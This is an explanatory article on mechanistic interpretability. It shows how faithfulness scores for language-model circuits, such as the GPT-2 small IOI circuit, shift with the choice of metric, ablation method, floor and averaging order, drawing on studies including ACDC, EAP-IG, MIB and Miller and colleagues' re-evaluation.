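# Measurement stability in interpretability: when logit difference, faithfulness and baselines disagree about the same circuit

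## What a circuit is and how its quality is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the research on language models concerns circuits. A circuit is a small subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out one behaviour, such as completing a range of years or choosing the right name to end a sentence. As evidence, they score the circuit by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

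### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks that process the vector at each position separately.

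Most circuit work relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

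Since the stream is a sum, a component in layer 9 receives the output of a component in layer 2 directly. This is why researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. It has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). There are so many partly because each head has three separate inputs (the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies), and each input has its own edge from every earlier source.

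A circuit can be a set of nodes or a set of edges. A set of nodes is the coarser description because keeping a head means keeping all its links, whereas a set of edges can include a head's link to one later component and leave out the rest.

### The indirect object task

The scoring of circuits in language models began with *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

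If A stands for the right answer and B for the name that occurs twice, this sentence has the names in the order BABA. Swapping the first two names gives the order ABBA. To make the clean prompts, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, used each in both orders, and filled them with names from a list of 100. For the corrupted prompts, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names (ABC), as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The next word should still be a name, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. Hanna and colleagues instead change only the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely.

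The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means the right name gets about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. But the measure leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The right name's average probability was only 49%, so much of the rest must go to words other than the two names.

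The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. A later group, the S-inhibition heads, uses that signal at the end of the sentence to reduce attention to "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more groups of heads in the circuit make it harder to score. Negative name mover heads reduce the logit of the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference. Backup name mover heads contribute little until someone disables the ordinary name movers, and then start doing the same copying, so a head's apparent importance depends on which other heads are active. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

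Researchers still use the IOI task long after GPT-2 small was superseded. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called the IOI circuit the most studied language model circuit in the literature, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses the task on GPT-2 small as one of its test cases. This makes results easy to compare, but it also means that much of what we know about the stability of circuit scores comes from one small model and a set of template sentences.

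### One evaluation, step by step

The best-known claim about the IOI circuit comes from Wang and colleagues, who calculated that it achieves 87% of the full model's performance.

1. They ran the full model on clean prompts and averaged the logit difference, which came to 3.56.
2. They ran the model on ABC prompts and, for each head at each token position, averaged its output over prompts from the same template.
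3. They ran the model on the clean prompts again and overwrote the output of every head outside the circuit with its stored average. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. The remaining heads computed as usual, though on a stream that now contained the substituted values.
4. They read off the logits of the two names and averaged the difference.
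5. They compared the two averages. The gap was 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, and this leaves 87%.

The procedure kept all twelve MLP blocks intact, and Wang and colleagues found that the model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer. The 87% therefore applies to 26 heads working with every MLP block, which is a weaker claim than "26 heads do 87% of the task".

A circuit of edges needs a finer version of step 3, because a head may have some connections inside the circuit and others outside it. Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt and build the input to each node edge by edge. Let *z* be the output that the source node produces in this run, *z′* its output on the corrupted prompt, and *i* a switch that equals 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The edge then delivers

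*i* · *z* + (1 − *i*) · *z′*

and the node's input is the sum of these terms over all its incoming edges. With every switch at 1 this is the full model on the clean prompt. With every switch at 0 it gives the same result as running the model on the corrupted prompt.

### What to put in place of a removed component

Ablation means replacing an activation so that it no longer carries information about the prompt. There are three common ways to do it.

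Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the simplest option, but Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and removing it can damage computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy in practice.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, as in step 2 above. This removes information that varies across the set and preserves information that is constant, so the result depends on which prompts are used. In every IOI prompt, one name occurs twice. An average over IOI prompts would preserve that fact, which the circuit is supposed to detect, so Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts.

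Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from a corrupted prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues preferred it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into internal states far from any it actually reaches. Hanna and colleagues also used it, but considered mean ablation a reasonable alternative and expected it to give similar results.

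The choice of ablation changes what the test measures, which Miller and colleagues explain with the IOI circuit. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, because the zeros remove that information from the rest of the model. Under mean ablation over ABC prompts, the rest of the model still carries the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the candidates. A circuit could therefore score well under one method and badly under the other, even if both tests were done correctly.

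### How programs find circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, tracing influence backwards from the logits one group of heads at a time. Most later studies use automatic procedures, three of which appear repeatedly.

- ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works from the output back to the input and deletes each edge whose corruption raises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's distribution over next tokens lies from the full model's, by less than a set threshold.
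- Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested against ACDC, estimates the effect of corrupting each edge by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the score, and keeps the edges with the largest estimates.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages that gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, because the gradient at the clean input alone can be zero even for an edge that matters.

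EAP is attractive because it estimates each edge's effect using only two forward passes and one backward pass in total, while ACDC needs a new forward pass for each edge it tries. The estimates are rough, though. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation (R² of 0.27) between the estimates and the measured effects of corrupting each edge. EAP nevertheless recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of their three tasks.

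Each of these procedures needs a metric, a way of corrupting activations (an ablation), and a rule for how many edges to keep. Scoring the resulting circuit also requires a metric and an ablation, which may differ from those used to find it.

### Three things called "baseline"

The word "baseline" has three meanings in this literature, and papers do not always make clear which one they intend.

"Baseline" can mean the replacement value, which is the activation substituted for the original. Changing this value changes what the model computes during the test.

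"Baseline" can also mean the floor, the score that counts as zero. For the 87% figure, the floor is a logit difference of zero, where the two names have equal logits. Hanna and colleagues instead subtract the full model's score on corrupted prompts, so that 0 stands for performance on corrupted prompts and 1 for performance on clean ones. Changing the floor changes only the reported number, not the activations.

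Finally, "baseline" can mean a null circuit, which should not explain the behaviour and which researchers score for comparison. For instance, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compares discovered circuits with random ones of the same size. A null circuit affects neither the computation nor the scale, but it can change how impressive a score looks.

The replacement value and the floor are easy to confuse because they often change together. If the floor is the score of the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated, changing the replacement value also changes the floor.

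### One circuit, several scores

Wang and colleagues used "baseline" in yet another sense, for a simpler, naive circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers. They defined faithfulness as the gap in logit difference from the full model, so a lower score is better. The naive circuit scored 0.1, and their full set of 26 heads scored 0.46. By the measure behind the 87% figure, the naive circuit was at least as good as the one they proposed.

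Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because of a second test, completeness, which measures whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same set of heads is removed from both. When they chose the sets at random, or removed one whole class of heads at a time, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model and the naive one did not. But when they used a greedy search to find the most damaging sets, both circuits failed badly. For the 26-head circuit, the discrepancy reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A reader who saw only the greedy search results would think that large parts of the mechanism were missing, even though the circuit looked nearly finished on the first test. Wang and colleagues published both results and acknowledged that gaps remained.

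That disagreement arose within a single paper, in which one team used one kind of ablation. Comparing papers leaves more room for disagreement. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven published studies and found that no two were identical. When they rescored the IOI circuit under other reasonable settings, some scores were lower than the original and others were higher, including some above 100%. Faithfulness can also be calculated with several formulas, which can rank the same circuits differently.

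These scores can all be correct, because each measures something slightly different. Problems arise when someone uses one of them to support a general conclusion, such as that one discovery method finds better circuits than another. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT*, a paper on a software toolkit for circuit analysis, that changing the ablation alone can reverse that ranking. Conclusions about where in the model a behaviour takes place can also change with the analysis. Mahale ran thousands of defensible analyses of the IOI task on GPT-2 small. The most common result was that the behaviour takes place in the early layers, and the second most common was that it takes place in the late layers.

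## How the formulas let logit difference and faithfulness disagree

Simple arithmetic explains most of the conflicts between the formulas for faithfulness. Nearly all the formulas use three quantities: F(M), the full model's logit difference averaged over the prompts; F(C), the same average for the circuit; and F(∅), the floor, here the empty circuit's score.

| Score | Formula | Best value | Question |
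|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | F(C) | As high as possible | How far does the circuit put the right answer above the wrong one? |
| Recovered share | F(C) / F(M) | 100% | What fraction of the model's logit difference does the circuit reach? |
| Absolute gap | F(C) − F(M), ignoring the sign | 0 | How many logits separate the circuit from the model? |
| Normalised faithfulness | (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)) | 1 | How much of the distance from the floor to the model does the circuit cover? |
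| KL divergence | Sum over all tokens of p(M) · ln(p(M) / p(C)) | 0 | Do the circuit and the model assign the same probabilities to every possible next token? |
| Answer agreement | Share of prompts with the same top token | 100% | Would the circuit and the model output the same word? |

In the KL divergence row, p(M) and p(C) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to a token. In the table's terms, Wang and colleagues' faithfulness is the absolute gap, their 87% is a recovered share, and Hanna and colleagues use normalised faithfulness. Some researchers replace answer agreement with task accuracy, which compares the circuit's top token with the correct answer instead of the model's top token. If the model makes mistakes, a circuit that always matches its top token has perfect agreement but imperfect accuracy.

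### A better answer and a worse match

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0 and a floor of 1.0, and two candidate circuits reach 3.7 and 5.5.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Recovered share | 92.5% | 137.5% |
| Absolute gap | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalised faithfulness | 0.90 | 1.50 |

Circuit B has the higher logit difference, but circuit A is much closer to the model. The target for both ratios is 100%, so A's 92.5% is a better match than B's 137.5%. A reader used to percentages where higher is better could easily pick B.

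B can exceed the full model because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Say the helpful components add 4.5 to the floor of 1.0 and a few harmful ones subtract 1.5, which gives the model's 4.0. A circuit with all the helpful components and none of the harmful ones then reaches 5.5. Circuit A might contain all the harmful components and helpful ones worth 4.2, which comes to 3.7. B performs the task better than the model does, but it is a poor description of the model because it lacks machinery worth 1.5 logits. (Real components, such as the backup heads in the IOI circuit, rarely add up this neatly.)

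The same problem is harder to see when a circuit's omissions cancel out. A circuit that lacks all the harmful components and also lacks helpful ones worth 1.5 has a logit difference of exactly 4.0. Its gap is 0, its recovered share is 100% and its normalised faithfulness is 1, despite both omissions. Something like this may explain why Wang and colleagues' naive IOI circuit, which had no negative name movers, came closer to the model's logit difference than their 26-head circuit did.

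Whether a search finds the harmful components depends on how it ranks edges. Hanna and colleagues rank them by the absolute size of their effect. They note that choosing the edges with the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit but would discard components that matter because they hurt performance. Conmy and colleagues saw this happen on the IOI task, where runs that optimised the logit difference recovered none of the negative heads.

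Even without signed ranking, a high score can be suspicious. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks asks GPT-2 small to complete phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with the name of the category ("gems"). EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, but the circuits built from the measured effect of each edge did not reach full faithfulness. EAP-IG tries to approximate those measured effects, so Hanna and colleagues suspected that its circuit might perform well because it lacked negative heads.

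### The same circuit over a different floor

Normalised faithfulness can also be written as

1 − (F(M) − F(C)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

The numerator is the shortfall in logits, and the denominator is the distance between the model and the floor. Keep circuit A at 3.7 and the model at 4.0, so that the shortfall stays at 0.3, and move only the floor:

| Floor | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
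| 0 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 3.0 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| 3.9 | −2.00 | 16.00 |

The formula divides by zero when the floor is 4.0. The recovered share is the special case where the floor is zero, so it differs from normalised faithfulness for most circuits.

All of these floors could occur. If the corrupted prompts swap the two names so that the other name becomes correct, the empty circuit favours the wrong answer about as strongly as the model favours the right one, and the floor is near −4. If the corrupted prompts remove only the evidence for either name, the floor is near zero. A floor of 3.0 means that the ablation left most of the relevant information in place, so the circuit has only one logit to recover, and a shortfall of 0.3 is a large part of that. In a real test, changing the replacement value would usually change the circuit's own score too.

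The ranking of A and B by closeness to 1 is the same in every row, because both circuits have the same denominator. Comparisons across tasks, models or ablations can mislead, because the denominators differ. A faithfulness of 0.70 on one task and 0.96 on another can correspond to the same shortfall in logits.

### Averaging first or dividing first

Most papers report one percentage for a whole set of prompts. It can be calculated by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, or by dividing on each prompt and averaging the results. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the first method gives a recovered share of 100%. The second method gives 75% on one prompt and 300% on the other, which average to 187.5%.

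The 100% results from two one-logit errors that cancel when averaged. The 187.5% comes mostly from the prompt on which the model barely distinguished the two answers, since dividing by 0.5 turns a one-logit error into 200 percentage points. The absolute gap also depends on when the averaging is done. It is 0 if the logit differences are averaged before the gap is computed, and 1.0 if the gap is computed for each prompt and then averaged. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel when it is averaged.

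A small denominator may have contributed to a very unusual score in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024). The paper studies how models read garden-path sentences, which first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. After "The guitarist knew the song", for example, a full stop fits one reading and "was" fits the other. Hanna and Mueller looked for the circuits behind this choice in Pythia-70m, a small open model. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few easier-to-interpret directions.

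For sentences like the one about the guitarist, a circuit of 155 features had a normalised faithfulness of 0.20. For sentences like "After the politician signed the bill", followed by a comma or by "was", a circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48. Hanna and Mueller describe the second result as a logit difference over 300% higher than the model's. But a faithfulness of 3.48 means that the circuit's distance above the floor is 248% greater than the model's.

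They attribute this to the many features outside the set of 65 that push towards the garden-path reading, which is the negative direction under their metric. In support, they report that faithfulness moves towards 1, slowly and not in a straight line, as they lower the threshold and admit more features. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand.

Missing negative features would produce a score above 1, but so could the way Hanna and Mueller's formula divides on each prompt before averaging. Their sentences are ambiguous by design, so the model's preference may be close to the floor on some of them, and dividing by such a small difference can make the ratio very large. Their dataset has 24 sentences of each type. If 23 of them had a ratio of exactly 1 and one had a ratio of 60.5, the average would be 3.48. The trend towards 1 does not rule this out, because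 every ratio approaches 1 as a circuit grows into the full model. Checking the individual ratios would show whether a few prompts are inflating the average. Hanna and Mueller claim only to have labelled the most influential features, and both the low and high scores support that caution.

### Tokens that the logit difference leaves out

Every score so far except KL divergence and answer agreement depends on only two tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has three: the right name, the wrong name and some other word. With logits of 5, 2 and 0, the right name has a probability of about 0.95. With logits of 5, 2 and 6, its probability is about 0.27. The logit difference is 3 both times, so the gap between the two logit differences is 0 and the recovered share is 100%. But the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is about 1.23, and the most likely output changes from the right name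 to the other word.

On the IOI task, GPT-2 small assigns much of its probability to words other than the two names. A circuit could preserve the logit difference between the names and still change the rest of the output.

Conmy and colleagues argued for KL divergence over the logit difference when they designed ACDC. One reason was that KL divergence works for any next-token prediction, because nobody has to choose a right and a wrong token. Another was that a circuit's logit difference can be higher or lower than the model's, whereas KL divergence rises when the circuit departs from the model in either direction. If the vocabulary contained only the two names, circuit A from the example above would have a KL divergence of 0.0009 from the model and circuit B one of 0.013, so A would count as closer to the model. Both circuits put the right name first, so they score the same on answer agreement.

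Conmy and colleagues also tried to repair the logit difference by having ACDC match the model's value instead of maximising it. Under this rule, ACDC deletes an edge if doing so increases the absolute gap between the circuit's score and the model's by less than the threshold. The effect depends on whether the circuit scores above or below the model. Suppose the model scores 3.55 and an edge contributes 0.5. If the circuit scores 3.0, deleting the edge widens the gap from 0.55 to 1.05, so ACDC keeps it if the threshold is small. If the circuit scores 5.0, deleting the same edge narrows the gap from 1.45 to 0.95, so ACDC removes it even though it is useful. In an early version of the algorithm that used the logit difference, the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, so which edges ACDC kept depended on the order in which it visited them.

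To compare the metrics, Conmy and colleagues treated circuits from earlier papers as correct and measured how well ACDC separated edges inside those circuits from edges outside them. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. With corrupted-prompt ablation, ACDC scored 0.869 on the IOI task with KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, it scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the task's own metric, a difference in probabilities. On a task of completing Python documentation, its scores with the two metrics were close, at 0.982 and 0.972.

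ACDC did better with KL divergence in these results, but this does not show that KL divergence is the better metric in general. In the same comparison, a method that ranks heads by their gradients did better on the IOI task with logit difference (0.836) than with KL divergence (0.789). People also built the reference circuits by hand and may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge. They call KL divergence the least flawed of the metrics they tried. KL divergence also did not solve the problem of negative heads, which appeared on the IOI task only when the threshold was very small.

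Hanna and colleagues found that the results of gradient-based search similarly depend on the metric. On the IOI task, the EAP and EAP-IG circuits stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the search used the logit difference, while circuits built from measured edge effects quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG did not fall behind when it used KL divergence. Plain EAP cannot use KL divergence because it takes its gradient only at the clean prompt, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

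KL divergence has the opposite weakness to the logit difference, because it counts changes unrelated to the task. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "Mary", 0.02 to "John", 0.30 to "her" and 0.18 to "the", and a circuit gives 0.50, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.38. The top token and the probabilities of both names are unchanged, but the circuit's KL divergence is about 0.20. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that recommends task accuracy for this reason, and reports both measures. Which score is preferable depends on the claim. The two names are enough to test whether a circuit chooses between them, but a claim that it reproduces the model's output on these prompts must also account for "her" and "the".

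### One benchmark, two kinds of faithfulness

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods. Its circuit track covers four tasks on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes: to find the components that help with a task, and to find every component that affects it, including those that make it worse. MIB has a separate score for each purpose, which makes the choice between them explicit.

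Both scores begin with normalised faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues measure at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction k of the edges, the scores are:

- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f(k). Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Zero is best.

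As long as the faithfulness curve stays at or below 1, the two areas add up to 1, so any increase in CPR lowers CMD by the same amount and improves both scores. The scores can conflict only where a circuit's faithfulness exceeds 1. A method that produced circuits like A at every size, with a faithfulness of 0.90, would score 0.90 on CPR and 0.10 on CMD. A method that always produced circuits like B would score 1.50 and 0.50, which is better on CPR but worse on CMD, where lower is better.

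Actual methods do swap ranks, most clearly on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects with Llama-3.1 8B. Node attribution patching (NAP) is the version of EAP that scores nodes instead of edges. Here it scores single dimensions of a component's output. NAP-IG adds integrated gradients.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1.87 | 0.33 |
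| NAP | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Random circuits | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Of all the tested methods, NAP-IG is the best on CPR and EAP is the best on CMD. The public test set for this task has only 50 questions, but results were nearly the same on a private set of the same size, where NAP-IG scored 1.84 on CPR and 0.33 on CMD, and EAP scored 1.06 and 0.12. Mueller and colleagues write that node-level circuits do poorly on both metrics, which is true of most of their results but not of CPR on this task.

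On the IOI task with GPT-2 small, four methods score almost the same on CMD but very differently on CPR. EAP, EAP-IG and UGS (which learns which edges to keep) all scored 0.03 on CMD, and circuits from measured edge effects scored 0.02. On CPR, the scores ranged from 0.97 for UGS to 2.30 for the measured effects. UGS trains its selection to keep the model's output distribution unchanged, so we would expect its CPR to be near 1.

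The two numbers in each pair describe different circuits. Mueller and colleagues built the CPR circuits from the components with the highest signed importance scores, and the CMD circuits from those whose scores had the largest magnitude. This gives every method a fair chance at both goals, but it means that the 1.87 and the 0.33 belong to two families of circuits derived from the same set of scores. Part of the conflict between them therefore comes from how the circuits were built.

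The areas also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges take up half of the horizontal axis, and those with up to 1% take up one hundredth. This explains the random circuits' scores. If a circuit recovers nothing with half of the edges and everything with all of them, the area under the straight line between those points is 0.25 and the area above it is 0.75. Researchers who want to interpret a circuit usually need a much smaller one. Hanna and colleagues, for example, aimed for 1–2% of the edges, a range that has very little influence on either area.

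EAP-IG had the best average on both scores, so the split makes little difference to someone who needs a single default method. On a particular task, though, a method's rank can depend on whether the goal is a circuit that performs well or one that resembles the model.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues' completeness test removes the same set of components K from the circuit C and the model M, and requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every K inside the circuit. Their minimality test checks for unnecessary components. For each component v in the circuit, it requires some set K of other circuit components such that removing v after K changes the score substantially, making |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| large.

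In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván use small examples to show that these formulas do not always match the ordinary meaning of the words.

In their example of a backup node, a task has two halves. Node A does one half. Node B1 does the other and suppresses B2, which would otherwise do B1's half. The circuit {A, B1} scores 1, the same as the full model, so it is faithful. Removing B1 lowers the circuit's score to 0.5, but removing B1 from the full model changes nothing, because B2 takes over. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and only {A, B1, B2} is both faithful and complete. Niels and Iván consider including B2 a design choice that one could defend or reject. B2 is idle on ordinary prompts, so it does not belong in a circuit meant to describe what the model does on them. But a circuit meant to predict what happens after damage to the model gives the wrong prediction without B2.

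Their second case is harder to defend. Node A does the whole task by itself. The model also contains one node that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1, and the final result is the sum of all three. The two constants cancel when both are present, but either one alone ruins the result. With zero ablation, the tests give:

| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
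| A, +1, −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three-node circuit passes the minimality test although two of its nodes, the constants, are useless. Removing either constant alone changes the score from 1 to 0, and the test never removes both together. Niels and Iván suggest applying the test to groups of nodes. The result also depends on how finely one divides the model. If the two constants count as one node, the full circuit is no longer minimal, because removing that node has no effect.

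The circuit {A, +1} fails the completeness test, but removing a node can make it complete. The sets K that the test covers include the empty set, for which the formula is just the absolute gap. Every unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete by definition, even if it is unfaithful because it contains too many nodes.

The disagreement caused by the constant nodes depends on zero ablation, which Niels and Iván chose for simplicity. Mean and resample ablation would replace a node that always outputs +1 with +1, so ablating it would change nothing, and {A, +1} would score 1. To cause the same disagreement under those ablations, the two nodes would have to vary from prompt to prompt and cancel each other on every prompt. The backup case does not depend on zero ablation in this way, and the IOI circuit contains real examples of it.

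### Removing a signal and restoring it

Backup nodes also cause two standard experiments to identify different components as important. In noising, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and corrupts one component to see what breaks. In denoising, the researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's clean activation to see what recovers. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with logic gates, where two components feed a third. The third component outputs 1 or 0 if it is an AND or OR gate, and the number of intact inputs if it is what they call an ADDER gate.

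| Gate | Noising: corrupt one of two clean inputs | Denoising: restore one of two corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR (needs either) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER (sums both) | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising one input at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate, because losing either one stops the output. It finds neither input of an OR gate, because the other input is enough to produce the output. Denoising one input at a time finds the inputs of the OR gate but not those of the AND gate, and both methods find the inputs of an ADDER gate. So if a component matters in one experiment and not in the other, that doesn't indicate a measurement error.

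Most discovery methods use noising, and which inputs to an OR gate they find depends on how they search. EAP scores each edge separately, with all the others intact, so it misses both inputs. When ACDC noises the first input, the output doesn't change, so it deletes that edge. Noising the second input then breaks the output, because the first is already gone, so ACDC keeps the second edge. ACDC therefore keeps whichever input it tests last, and a different search order can give a different circuit with the same faithfulness.

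Chen and colleagues use the gates to derive the smallest circuit that would satisfy each test. They define completeness differently from Wang and colleagues, by removing the circuit from the model and checking how badly the rest performs. Both faithful and complete circuits need every input of the ADDER gates. A faithful circuit also needs every input of the AND gates but only one input of each OR gate. A complete circuit instead needs every input of the OR gates but only one input of each AND gate, because removing one input disables the gate. Suppose components 1 and 2 feed an AND gate, components 3 and 4 feed an OR gate, and the model adds the two results. Then {1, 2, 3} is a smallest faithful circuit and {1, 3, 4} is a smallest complete one, and each fails the other test.

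Chen and colleagues looked for such gates in GPT-2 small by running ACDC, EAP and a third method on the IOI task, with both noising and denoising. They classed edges that only noising found as AND, edges that only denoising found as OR, and edges that both found as ADDER. They then removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. As the gates predict, removing one AND edge changed it about as much as removing two, removing one OR edge changed it little, and removing two ADDER edges changed it considerably more than removing one. It is less clear how much of a real network fits these gates, because components exchange vectors rather than ones and zeros, and the classification requires noising and denoising circuits of about the same size. If one circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges are misclassified.

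In the IOI circuit, the OR edges nearly always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while the AND edges joined heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found by noising and denoising together with circuits of the same number of edges found by noising alone. Removing the circuits found by both methods did more damage to the model, but the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. A faithfulness score alone therefore cannot show whether a circuit has one half of an OR gate or both.

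## Published circuits measured again with different settings

The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score came from a single procedure. In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested that circuit and two other published circuits, changing only how they tested them. The models were small by 2024 standards: GPT-2 small, Pythia-2.8B (an open model with 2.8 billion parameters) and a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks.

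### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. The table shows the choices made in three of the seven studies they surveyed: the IOI study by Wang and colleagues, the ACDC study by Conmy and colleagues, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the layers where a model recalls facts.

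| Choice | What the researcher decides | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | How finely to divide the model | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks | Whole layers |
| Component | Whether to replace nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges | Nodes |
| Value | What to put in | Mean over corrupted prompts | Activation from a corrupted prompt | Activation from the clean prompt |
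| Token positions | Whether to treat positions separately | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direction | Whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one | Damage | Damage | Repair |
| Set | Whether to replace the circuit's activations or all the others | All the others | All the others | The circuit's |

What counts as a good result depends on the direction of patching and on which components are patched. A researcher can run the model on a clean prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and check that the behaviour survives, or run it on a corrupted prompt, restore the circuit's clean activations, and check that the behaviour returns. Researchers call both results faithfulness, but the second test is more lenient because the signal from a restored component can travel on through connections outside the circuit. In the first test, if the researcher replaces every edge outside the circuit,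 information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

### The IOI circuit under other settings

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections, but they scored it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the recovered share rose substantially. When they also treated token positions separately, the median share was well over 100%. They find this concerning because, of all the settings they tried, this combination best matches the original hypothesis.

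Node ablation leaves every connection between the 26 heads in place, including those the published description omits, so it tests a larger circuit than the one in the diagram. The score rose when those extra connections were removed, so on balance they must push the output away from the right answer. The 87% therefore depended partly on connections outside the published circuit.

Scores fell when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a single ABC prompt instead of an average over many. The drop was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation. Scores were also consistently lower when they ablated at every token position instead of following the positions in the circuit's description. They do not explain either effect on this task.

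They then returned to node-level mean ablation, close to the original procedure, and varied smaller details:

- Prompts with the names in the order BABA scored systematically higher than those in the order ABBA. The 87% is an average over both, and Miller and colleagues do not explain the gap.
- The score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts behind each mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. A likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still carries traces of their particular names and pushes the model towards certain wrong answers. A larger sample dilutes those traces.
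- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing one average by the other, as the algebra of ratios allows.

The scores also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Small denominators can produce such outliers, but a few extreme ratios cannot widen the middle half of a distribution, so the circuit must also behave differently from the model on many ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and that high and low scores partly cancel out in the average.

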